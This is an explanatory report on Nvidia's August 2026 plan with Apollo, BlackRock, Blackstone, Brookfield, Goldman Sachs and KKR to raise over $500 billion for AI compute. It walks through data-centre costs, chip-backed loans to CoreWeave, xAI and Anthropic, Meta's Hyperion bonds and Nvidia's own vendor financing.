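# Nvidia's plan with six finance firms to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure

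## The announcement and the finance needed to understand it

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with six finance firms: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that generally does not bind the parties to complete the deal. Nvidia and the firms intend to set up compute financing platforms, which would raise outside money to buy compute and lease it to users. Compute is computing capacity for AI, meaning chips with their servers and networking, which users can buy or rent by the hour or year. Nvidia (2026) put the sum at over $500 billion "over time", without naming a date, and expected the customers to be AI labs, which develop AI models, along with other businesses and AI clouds. An AI cloud, such as CoreWeave, is a company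 that rents out AI chips and is smaller than the largest cloud providers. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said he had approached only these six firms and none had turned him down.

### The six firms

Five of the six firms invest money for pension funds, insurers, governments and individuals, and charge them fees. Such a firm's assets under management, the figure it quotes as its size, are therefore mostly its clients' money.

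Apollo managed about $1.05 trillion at the end of June 2026. It invests in private companies and in loans, and owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products. Blackstone manages over $1.3 trillion and describes itself as the world's largest manager of alternative assets, meaning holdings other than ordinary listed shares and bonds. Brookfield manages more than $1 trillion, and invests in, owns and runs infrastructure, energy and property. KKR invests in companies, loans and physical assets for its clients, and sells life insurance and retirement products through Global Atlantic. BlackRock manages investments for savers and institutions, and sells technology to other finance firms. The press release doesn't include assets under management for KKR or BlackRock.

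Goldman Sachs is the only bank among the six firms. Banks like it earn fees by arranging the sale of other companies' bonds and shares, and Brush and colleagues reported that Goldman hoped to be the lead arranger when debt from the plan reaches the public market. They also reported that Goldman's asset-management arm manages more than $4 trillion.

Apollo, Blackstone and Brookfield, the three firms whose sizes are given in the press release, together manage about $3.35 trillion, so $500 billion would be roughly 15% of that. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) predicted that the money would come from several parts of each firm, credit funds in some cases and insurance arms in others.

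### What a data centre costs

The industry measures large data centres in gigawatts. One gigawatt can power around a million American homes. Estimates of the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of capacity vary with the chips used and with who is estimating. *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates an up-front cost of $38 billion per gigawatt for a typical site in 2026. Huang has put it as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. At the midpoint of those two figures, $500 billion would pay for about eleven gigawatts.

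Computing equipment accounts for roughly two thirds of a data center's cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) divided a typical $44 billion into $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Foxconn, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, has priced a one-gigawatt site with the newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* lists up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. That comes to about $32 billion, or 69% of the total. Figures from the investment research firm Bernstein, reproduced in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, implied a somewhat lower share, because mechanical and electrical systems such as generators and transformers took close to a third of spending and the building was a further expense.

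Most of the remainder goes on what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning the site, the electricity supply and the building without its computing equipment. A building lasts far longer than a server, which matters to anyone lending against either. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that, to get the money back with a normal return, an owner must recover about 24 cents a year on each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents on each dollar spent on the building. The owner therefore has to recover the cost of the chips, which are the larger expense, almost twice as fast.

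### Who can pay, and who has to borrow

A company that cannot cover such a bill from its own income can raise money as equity or debt. Equity comes from owners, who share in the profits and take the first losses. Debt comes from lenders, whom the company must repay with interest however well it does. When someone buys a house, the deposit is equity and the mortgage is debt. If the house loses a tenth of its value, the loss comes out of the deposit.

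Until recently the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, needed little of either. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. That has been changing quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by these four in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, and put their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. Nvidia's whole $500 billion, however many years it takes to raise, is about two thirds of what the four plan to spend in 2026.

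Epoch AI found that, for the same four companies and Oracle, capital spending had been growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI presented this as a simple extrapolation, and the date moves by about a quarter depending on the starting point. The companies' results have so far supported the projection. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that in the quarter to September, Amazon took in $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet's cash from operations fell $9.1 billion short of its capital spending, about two quarters sooner than Epoch AI's trend line had projected.

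Companies this large can keep spending despite such a shortfall. All five remain profitable because they deduct a server's cost from profit gradually over its life, even though they pay for it at once. Investors will lend to them based on the strength of the whole business. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. All five companies' bonds are investment grade, meaning that credit-rating agencies rate them BBB- (or Baa3, on another agency's scale) or higher. Many insurers and pension funds require that rating for most of the debt they hold. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's figure and around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

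AI clouds are in a different position. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13–13.3 billion in 2026 and plans capital spending of $37–39 billion, nearly three times as much. In the third quarter, its net interest expense was $846 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, according to company results reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about 23 cents in interest for every dollar of revenue. CoreWeave has since ruled out new unsecured debt for now, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Unsecured debt is borrowing without collateral, which is property the lender may take if the borrower stops paying.

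AI labs have grown faster than AI clouds, but they too have short financial records. Lenders have only a few years of results to study, and none of those years include a downturn. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure in America, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion.

Nvidia gave this gap as its reason for the plan. "Access to capital is uneven," it wrote in a post on the announcement, and many AI companies and AI clouds could not yet get finance on the scale or at the cost they needed. Later in August, Huang told CNBC, in remarks relayed by Outlook Business, that many such companies are not investment grade and lack the financial record to raise money cheaply. Nvidia has a lot at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that about half of its data-centre revenue, which totalled $89 billion in the latest quarter, came from customers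 other than the largest cloud companies. Some of these customers, such as governments and long-established businesses, are not hard to finance, but sales to the rest depend on lenders being willing to fund them.

### Lending to a company without a long record

Lenders have standard ways of dealing with a borrower they do not fully trust, and one large financing for Anthropic used most of them. The chips were Google's, not Nvidia's, but Apollo-managed funds led the lending and Blackstone took part. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the structure in detail.

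Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI systems. The borrower was AI XPV Platform, not Anthropic. AI XPV Platform is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own specific assets and owe the debt raised against them. Two sisters who buy a flat to let might similarly set up a company that owns only the flat and owes only its mortgage, so that they would not lose their own homes because of a bad tenant. AI XPV Platform buys racks of equipment and leases them to Anthropic, with the racks as collateral for the debt. Lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds what the delivered equipment can secure.

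The vehicle has no business of its own. Its income comes from Anthropic, which has promised to lease the racks for five years. A customer's long-term promise to pay for compute is called an offtake contract, and it lets lenders predict the borrower's income. Similarly, a baker with a three-year order from a local school could borrow against it to buy a new oven. Offtake contracts also explain how CoreWeave can keep borrowing while it loses money. Its order backlog is about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times its revenue for 2026.

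An offtake contract is only useful to lenders if the customer can pay, so they also wanted a guarantee, which is a promise by someone else to pay if the customer does not, as when parents co-sign a student's lease. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits as more of Google's systems go into service, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then covers what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

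The interest rates give an idea of what that promise is worth. The largest group of guaranteed lenders accepted 5.75% on $24 billion, while the lenders of the last $4.5 billion had no guarantee and asked for 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders also have first claim on the money if the vehicle runs short. Debt with first claim is called senior and debt behind it is called junior, like a first and second mortgage on the same house.

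The residual value of equipment is what it is worth when a lease or loan ends. In a car lease, for example, the driver's monthly payments cover the expected fall in the car's price, and the leasing company bears the risk that the car comes back worth less than it expected. If a customer's payments for AI chips clear the whole debt, the lenders don't depend on the chips' resale price. If the payments clear only part of it, the lenders need the resale value to cover the rest. Nobody has much history for predicting how well AI chips hold their value, and a wrong estimate could be expensive. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three. In some of the August deals, Nvidia has offered to share the risk that the equipment ends up worth less than expected.

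Much of the lending in deals like Anthropic's is private credit, which means loans that investment funds and insurers make outside the banks and the public bond market. The lender and borrower negotiate the terms directly. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explained that these loans appeal to pension funds and to insurers that have sold annuities, because both owe payments for decades and look for assets that will bring in cash over a similar period. Firms such as Apollo and KKR structure data-centre financing as debt that those institutions can hold.

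Sources disagree about how scarce capital was in August 2026. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from CoreWeave and two other AI clouds, called capital the primary bottleneck in the build-out, ahead of compute itself. Companies that depend on borrowing may well see it that way. Epoch AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion two days after Nvidia's announcement. It had traced almost $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's programme, including $15.2 billion for the buildings, and judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs, at least where a richer supplier was prepared to carry part of the risk. Few AI clouds could offer lenders as much security as Anthropic, which had annualised revenue above $47 billion by May 2026 and backing from both Broadcom and Google for its debt.

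## Loans and bonds secured on AI chips, 2023 to mid-2026

Lenders had been accepting Nvidia's chips as collateral for three years before the August announcement, and four of the six firms had already taken part. Blackstone and BlackRock lent to CoreWeave in 2023 and 2024, Goldman Sachs helped arrange its later loans, and Apollo financed chips for xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. A third kind of deal, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, paid for buildings instead of chips but relied on a promise about the buildings' later value. Interest rates on these financings varied with who would cover a shortfall.

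### CoreWeave's loans

In the summer of 2023 CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to $2.3 billion against Nvidia's H100 chips. Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* called this use of the chips "unusual". The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led the lending, and the other lenders included BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle. CoreWeave said it would spend the money on hardware for contracts it had already signed, and on hiring.

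The loan was expensive, with an effective interest rate of about 15%, including fees and discounts, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Magnetar's funds, which provided part of the loan, also owned a significant stake in CoreWeave, and Magnetar had a seat on the company's board until March 2025. In 2024 the funds earned $66 million in interest on their part of the loan, and CoreWeave still owed them $438 million at the end of that year.

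Blackstone and Magnetar led a much larger loan to CoreWeave in May 2024. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024) lists BlackRock's funds and CDPQ, which invests Quebec's public pensions, among the other lenders. Banks became more prominent in July 2025, when Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led a loan for equipment to serve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CoreWeave named Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and six other banks as participants.

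Most of the loans have a floating interest rate, which lenders set as a margin over SOFR, the going rate for overnight dollar loans secured on US government bonds. A margin of four points means SOFR plus 4%.

| Date of loan | Maximum | Interest | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | About 15% with fees | March 2028 |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | About 11% with fees | August 2030 |
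| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4.00 points (about 9% with fees) | August 2030 |
| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | SOFR + 4.25 points (about 9% with fees) | March 2031 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed (about 7% with fees) | March 2032 |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50 points | November 2031 |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50 points | September 2031 |

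CoreWeave could borrow nearly $30 billion in total through these loans, but it had not drawn the full amount and had repaid some of what it drew. At the end of March 2026, it owed $11.8 billion on the first five loans, just under half of its total debt.

### How a delayed-draw loan works

All seven are delayed-draw term loans, which means the lenders promise a maximum sum at the start and the borrower takes it in stages. The March 2026 loan is the largest, and CoreWeave (2026) set out its terms in a quarterly filing.

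CoreWeave already had contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion when it raised an $8.5 billion loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The borrower is a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. The lenders have first claim on substantially everything the subsidiary owns, and on the shares in it.

The subsidiary can draw money until 30 June 2027 to buy and install equipment. The amount depends on the equipment's purchase price and on whether the subsidiary's expected income will cover its debt payments. The data-centre project must also meet certain conditions. CoreWeave can borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the last $1 billion only once the equipment is running steadily. It pays a fee of 0.5% a year on money it has not yet drawn.

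The subsidiary then repays the loan monthly from the customer's payments. Repayment begins after June 2027 at the latest, and can begin earlier for a site that misses its delivery date. The subsidiary must also keep a cash reserve of roughly three months' debt payments and operating costs, and use hedges to fix the interest rate on at least 95% of its floating-rate borrowing.

As in Anthropic's financing, releasing the loan in stages keeps the debt in proportion to the equipment that secures it. It also saves CoreWeave from paying full interest on cash it can't yet use.

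### What moved the interest rate

The interest margin on CoreWeave's loans fell from around four percentage points in 2025 to 2.25 in March 2026. The March loan's terms suggest that lenders were mostly relying on Meta, although CoreWeave presented the lower margin as a sign of growing confidence in its business. CoreWeave had guaranteed its earlier loans unconditionally. Lenders accepted a lower rate on the March loan even though it is non-recourse, which means that, apart from some limited guarantees, they can't pursue CoreWeave itself if its subsidiary fails to pay.

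Moody's rated the March loan A3, three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, and DBRS rated it A (low). CoreWeave described it as the first investment-grade financing secured on this kind of equipment and a customer contract. The fixed-rate part of the loan cost about 5.9%, while CoreWeave paid 9% or more on the unsecured bonds it sold in 2025. Market conditions may explain some of the difference, since the bonds were sold at least eight months earlier.

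In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged its next loan, for up to $3.1 billion, to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings. CoreWeave reported a margin of 4.50 points, twice the 2.25 points on its March loan. The May loan was rated Ba2 by Moody's and BB+ by Fitch, both below investment grade, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The two loans were about two months apart and paid for similar equipment, so the customers' credit probably accounts for most of the difference in margin. If CoreWeave draws the full amount, the extra 2.25 points will cost it about $70 million a year.

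CoreWeave closed the last loan in the table on 10 August 2026, the day of Nvidia's announcement. The loan has the same ratings as the May loan, but its margin is one percentage point higher. Earlier loans of this kind relied on customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. This loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts average about three. For the remaining two years or so, the lenders need CoreWeave to renew those contracts or find new customers for used chips.

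CoreWeave (2026) said the loan reflected "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand" and that investors had offered to lend more than it sought. The final price suggests that lenders wanted better terms than CoreWeave first proposed. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported that the margin rose during marketing from 4.25–4.5 percentage points to 5.5. Lenders also paid 97 cents for each dollar of debt, a discount worth at least another 0.6 of a point a year over five years. CoreWeave guaranteed the loan and agreed to keep the income available for debt payments at or above 1.35 times those payments.

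Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, gave another explanation on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said the loan was priced during one of the year's "most dislocated weeks for credit" and that the company's borrowing margins had since come back down. Both explanations could be true, and a single loan isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

Agrawal also said on the call that a typical five-year contract fully repays the debt on its equipment, after which CoreWeave can rent out the chips again. That describes the earlier loans better than the one CoreWeave had closed the day before. He added that the company's average cost of debt had fallen by almost three percentage points in a year, which would save about $1.1 billion annually. Dividing the saving by the fall in the rate gives an estimate of roughly $37 billion for CoreWeave's debt at the end of June, up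 from $25 billion three months earlier.

### Chips bought for xAI

Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm with large holdings in Musk's companies, set up a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure to buy chips and lease them to xAI. The arrangement was closer to equipment leasing than to CoreWeave's cloud service.

Apollo (2026) announced in January that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for the Valor fund's purchase of $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips. Apollo had made the loan the previous November, according to LongPort's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*, which relayed a report by The Information that a second loan was close. The second loan, almost the same size, followed in February 2026. Together, the loans provided about $7 billion for $10.8 billion of equipment.

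Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors, gives the terms of the February deal. A new special-purpose vehicle bought the chips and leased them out for five years. It borrowed $3.5 billion at a fixed 7.375%, due in February 2031, and Valor led the equity raise for the other $1.9 billion. The lease is "triple net", meaning the user pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. The debt has a private investment-grade rating, which the agency shares with investors but does not publish.

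The vehicle repays its lenders from the rent it collects. To pay off $3.5 billion over five years at that interest rate, without selling the chips or taking out a new loan, it would have to pay lenders about $860 million a year.

The lenders have two other protections. The equity is 35% of the purchase price, so its owners would lose $1.9 billion before the lenders lost anything. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026, guarantees the lease. Apollo did not mention a guarantee when it announced the first deal in January, although an Apollo partner already described that investment as "downside-protected". At that point the protection consisted of the equity, the chips and a lease with a subsidiary of an AI lab less than three years old.

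Nvidia invested in the Valor fund as an "anchor limited partner", an early backer that puts in money but does not run the fund. Its investment is part of the equity, which is repaid only after Apollo's loan. Because the fund bought Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gained a sale and took on some of the risk that the lease would fail. LongPort reported that Apollo also planned to invest in the equity of the second vehicle.

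AI XPV Platform, which leases equipment to Anthropic, used a similar design in June 2026. Its backers intend it to support more than 20 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2028, according to *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution For Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (Chowdhry, 2026).

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, to develop Hyperion. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The roughly $27 billion cost covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta received about $3 billion from the venture at the start, partly in return for the land and construction work it had contributed.

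A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds. Morgan Stanley arranged the sale. PIMCO was one of the buyers, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). *Study*, by the Substack writer findvalue23, gives the interest rate as 6.58% and the S&P rating as A+, one step below Meta's, and assumes that the bonds mature in 2049.

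Meta's rent is supposed to repay the bonds, but Meta committed to only four years, after which it can extend the leases or leave. The property news site Bisnow noted that the largest cloud companies usually sign for at least ten years. On its own, a four-year lease would be poor security for a bond that lasts more than two decades, because few other tenants could fill a campus of that size.

Meta dealt with this by giving a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease, and certain conditions are met, it must pay the venture a sum based on the campus's value at the time, up to a cap. To use invented figures, if Meta had guaranteed $20 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion when it left, it would owe $6 billion, provided the cap was at least that high. According to findvalue23, Meta also agreed to cover construction costs above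 105% of the budget and to pay rent even if the buildings were late.

The arrangement costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing. The venture's debt cost about 1.1 percentage points more than Meta's own long-dated bonds, which were paying 5.44%. That adds about $310 million a year on the full $27.3 billion. The venture's bonds soon rose about 10% in price, which suggests Meta could have offered investors a lower interest rate.

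In return, Meta can leave early and keeps the debt off its balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a capital-markets magazine, argued that this accounting is hard to reconcile with the risk investors believe they are taking. If the bonds are nearly as safe as Meta's own because Meta backs them, it is harder to argue that they are not Meta's debt. EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgements.

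### What protected the lenders

The deals with the best ratings relied mainly on the customer's credit. Meta's contracts supported both CoreWeave's March loan and the Hyperion bonds, and SpaceX's guarantee supported the second Valor deal. CoreWeave's guarantee of its other loans protects lenders less than it appears to, because CoreWeave depends on the same customers as the borrowers. If several of those customers stopped paying, CoreWeave and the borrower would be in trouble at the same time.

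Fast repayment matters more when the collateral is chips rather than buildings. With repayments under way, the balance of CoreWeave's 2024 loan fell 12% in the first quarter of 2026, from $5.0 billion to $4.4 billion. The 2023 loan is shrinking more slowly, by about $115 million a quarter. Unless those instalments grow, about $630 million, more than a quarter of the original sum, will be left for the final payment in March 2028.

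The chips themselves are lenders' least proven protection. Only CoreWeave's August loan openly relies on what the chips can earn after the first contracts end, and it carries the highest margin of the five loans since mid-2025. CoreWeave recently signed a contract running into 2029 for A100 chips, a model introduced in 2020, which is some evidence that older chips keep earning. However, it signed the contract during a shortage, and lenders would most need to resell chips during a glut.

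The chip maker did not guarantee the debt in any of these three financings. Nvidia could lose the money it invested in the Valor fund, but Apollo had no claim on Nvidia beyond that investment. In June 2026, Broadcom did guarantee most of the lending for Anthropic's equipment.

### Covenant trouble

CoreWeave's July 2025 loan for OpenAI's equipment came closest to trouble. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances and conduct. Breaking one can count as a default even if the borrower has made every payment.

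CoreWeave and its lenders changed the loan's covenants on 31 December 2025. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) reported that they cut the minimum cash requirement to $100 million for some months of 2026. They also postponed the first tests of two ratios, one comparing income with debt payments and the other tracking how far the customer contract is being fulfilled. Until 28 October 2026, CoreWeave may fix any breach of these two covenants with an "equity cure", in which the owner puts in enough new money to pass the test. After that date, it can't use equity cures for more than three months in a row, according to iTiger.

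CoreWeave said the changes brought the loan into line with its expected delivery schedule. The amounts drawn are consistent with a delay. CoreWeave had drawn only $340 million of the $2.6 billion five months after signing, and $1.7 billion by the end of March 2026. Lending in stages had limited how much the lenders had at stake, but the covenants were based on revenue that would start only once the equipment was running.

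Lenders had earlier granted CoreWeave a "limited waiver" on one of its credit agreements, according to BamSEC's catalogue of documents for the company's 2025 stock-market listing. The listing required CoreWeave to repay a separate $1 billion loan early, which it did in April 2025.

CoreWeave's filings up to March 2026 show no missed payments on its chip-backed loans, but the company has never had to make those payments in a weak market for compute. In August 2026 it was largely sold out of both older and new Nvidia chips and had just raised its prices by about 25%.

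## How Nvidia supported its own customers before August 2026

Nvidia guaranteed none of the debt in the CoreWeave, xAI and Hyperion financings, but by the summer of 2026 it was buying its customers' shares, promising to rent capacity from them, backing some of their leases and giving some buyers longer to pay. Such help is called vendor financing, in which a seller uses loans, guarantees, investments or extended payment terms to help customers buy its products. Nvidia (2026) disclosed the amounts in its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July 2026, which ended two weeks before it announced its plan with the six finance firms.

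Nvidia says it provides this support because AI clouds and AI labs want more compute than they can finance, which is much the same reason it gives for the August plan. According to the filing, these companies cannot yet sign long-term contracts for infrastructure or borrow on investment-grade terms. Nvidia expects its largest cloud customers to keep arranging their own sites. In June 2026 Nvidia sold five-year bonds at 4.5%, about half the rate on the unsecured bonds that CoreWeave, an AI cloud, sold in 2025. A lender who doubts an AI cloud may therefore much prefer a promise from Nvidia.

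On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said that AI labs Nvidia expected to support with its own balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business the following year.

### Buying shares in customers

When Nvidia buys new shares in a customer, the customer gets cash that it never has to repay. If the customer fails, Nvidia could lose its whole investment, but no more.

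As of 26 July, Nvidia held $99 billion of these investments and had committed to buy $25 billion more. It had about $48 billion each in listed and private companies. The remaining $3 billion or so was in what Nvidia calls infrastructure financiers, which probably include the Valor fund that bought chips for xAI. Nvidia's stakes in these financiers had more than tripled in three months.

Nvidia had spent much less on these investments than the $99 billion they were worth. Its holdings were worth about $40 billion in January 2026. Over the next six months it bought $42 billion of shares, sold $7 billion and recorded almost $24 billion of gains, mostly on shares it still held. Roughly a quarter of the total therefore came from rising valuations, and those gains could disappear as quickly. Temporary restrictions on $36.9 billion of its listed holdings also made it hard for Nvidia to sell quickly.

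Some of the money went to companies that don't buy chips. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* lists Corning, which supplies optical connections for data centres, alongside the AI clouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Nvidia planned to put another $2 billion into CoreWeave, a clearer case of a supplier funding its customer.

Most of the money that went to customers went to AI labs. Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading ones, and called this a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases. In the six months to July, all of Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies came to about 60% of its free cash flow. That does not seem like a small fraction, but Kress may have had a longer period in mind,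 and the purchases include companies other than labs.

The further $25 billion depends on conditions that the filing does not specify. Nvidia expects to pay $18 billion of it by the end of January 2027.

### From $100 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is probably its largest, but the original plan was much bigger. On 22 September 2025, the two companies announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (Nvidia, 2025), starting in the second half of 2026.

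The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a Financial Times report that the money would come in steps of $10 billion as data-centre capacity came online. Kress has estimated that Nvidia could get about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt from its Vera Rubin systems. If each step matched a gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested about a quarter of its revenue from the equipment, and OpenAI would have had to find the rest elsewhere. Nvidia could also have stopped investing if OpenAI stopped building.

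The companies expected to settle the details within weeks but did not. Fortune (2025) reported that Kress told an investment conference in early December, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement". Two months later Huang, the chief executive at the time, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment". According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately. His description fits the wording of the letter, although many people had expected more because of the headline figure.

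On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so Nvidia's share would buy a little under 4% of the company. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*, citing the Financial Times, described Nvidia's investment as replacing the $100 billion framework, not as a first instalment of it.

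Nvidia seems to have paid OpenAI the $30 billion in stages. In the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia invested a total of $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, so it still owed OpenAI at least $11.4 billion. In the next quarter it added a net $13.1 billion to its private holdings. That would have been enough to finish paying OpenAI by July, but only if nearly all of it went to OpenAI. Nvidia's accounts do not give a separate figure for OpenAI.

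### Promising to rent unsold capacity

Lenders to an AI cloud company worry that customers won't fill its data centres. Nvidia has addressed this by promising to buy capacity that other customers don't.

CoreWeave disclosed an early version of this support in September 2025. Nvidia agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy any data-centre capacity CoreWeave could not sell to its own customers. CoreWeave gave the order an initial value of $6.3 billion. A guarantee like this lets a company show lenders a minimum income before it has customers. CoreWeave was largely sold out by August 2026, so Nvidia would have had little to buy then.

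In the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia introduced a broader model of support for several unnamed AI clouds. Its commitments under these agreements totalled $36 billion and typically last six years. Kress said on the August call that lenders usually want an AI cloud to commit its whole capacity to one customer under a long offtake contract. Many AI clouds would prefer to sell to various customers, including startups whose commitments do little to reassure lenders.

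An agreement starts with what Kress called a "take-or-pay" commitment, under which Nvidia must pay for part of a data centre's capacity even if Nvidia doesn't use it. The AI cloud borrows against this commitment and buys Nvidia's equipment. If another customer will pay more for the capacity, the AI cloud may supply that customer instead without asking Nvidia's permission, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks accordingly. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of the AI cloud's revenue above the guaranteed minimum.

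In a hypothetical deal, Nvidia commits $100 million a year for computing capacity. If other customers pay $140 million for that capacity, Nvidia pays nothing and may take a share of the extra $40 million. If nobody else wants it, Nvidia pays the full $100 million and receives computing time it may not need.

Nvidia therefore bears the loss from weak demand on the capacity it has promised to rent, and the AI cloud's owners and lenders bear the loss on the rest. Nvidia can use some unsold capacity for its own research, but it warns in its filing that it might be unable to use or resell all of it. It would also be paying for this capacity while selling fewer chips, because the market would already have too much compute.

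It is less clear what would happen if an AI cloud went bankrupt. Nvidia has promised to pay for a service, so the lenders would presumably need somebody to keep the data centre running before they could collect. A guarantee of the debt itself, like the one Broadcom gave Anthropic's lenders, does not depend on the data centre running.

Kress stressed that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders still judged every deal. She also said Nvidia would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again through its share of the rental revenue. The first payment is much more certain because Nvidia receives it at the start, while the second depends on how well the AI cloud does over the following years.

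### Backing leases and signing them

An AI cloud company needs a building with power before it can install chips, and landlords want a tenant who can pay rent for years. In the financial year to January 2026, Nvidia guaranteed the data-centre leases of some AI cloud companies. If a tenant defaults, Nvidia must cover the tenant's lease obligations. In return, Nvidia received warrants, which are rights to buy the tenants' shares at a set price.

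The most Nvidia could owe under these guarantees is $3.5 billion. The AI clouds have placed $712 million in escrow, which limits Nvidia's net loss to about $2.8 billion. Nvidia's exposure falls as the tenants pay their rent over five to seven years. It hardly changed between January and July 2026, which suggests that most of the rent had yet to be paid.

These guarantees cover land, power and the building shell. They protect the landlord, but give companies that have lent against the tenant's chips no claim on Nvidia. Those lenders still benefit indirectly, because a tenant that keeps its site can keep earning money from its chips. In August 2026, Nvidia used the same method at about thirty times the scale when it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centres.

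Nvidia has signed the leases itself for some other data centres, which it expects to hand over to other companies. It has committed to $20 billion of rent on them, about $17 billion of which falls due after January 2031. The leases last about fifteen years and should begin between early 2027 and January 2029, depending on when builders finish.

As the tenant, Nvidia owes rent from the day a lease begins until another company takes it over, even if the building stands empty. A guarantor would owe money only if the tenant failed to pay. Nvidia would also lose money if it could find a replacement tenant only at a lower rent. The filing mentions the cost of delays in handing the leases over, but does not say whether Nvidia would remain liable if a replacement tenant later stopped paying.

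Signing early can still be worthwhile because suitable sites with power are scarce and take years to prepare, and a customer without a site cannot use Nvidia's chips. On the August call, Huang compared the effort with the company's older practice of securing memory from suppliers well in advance.

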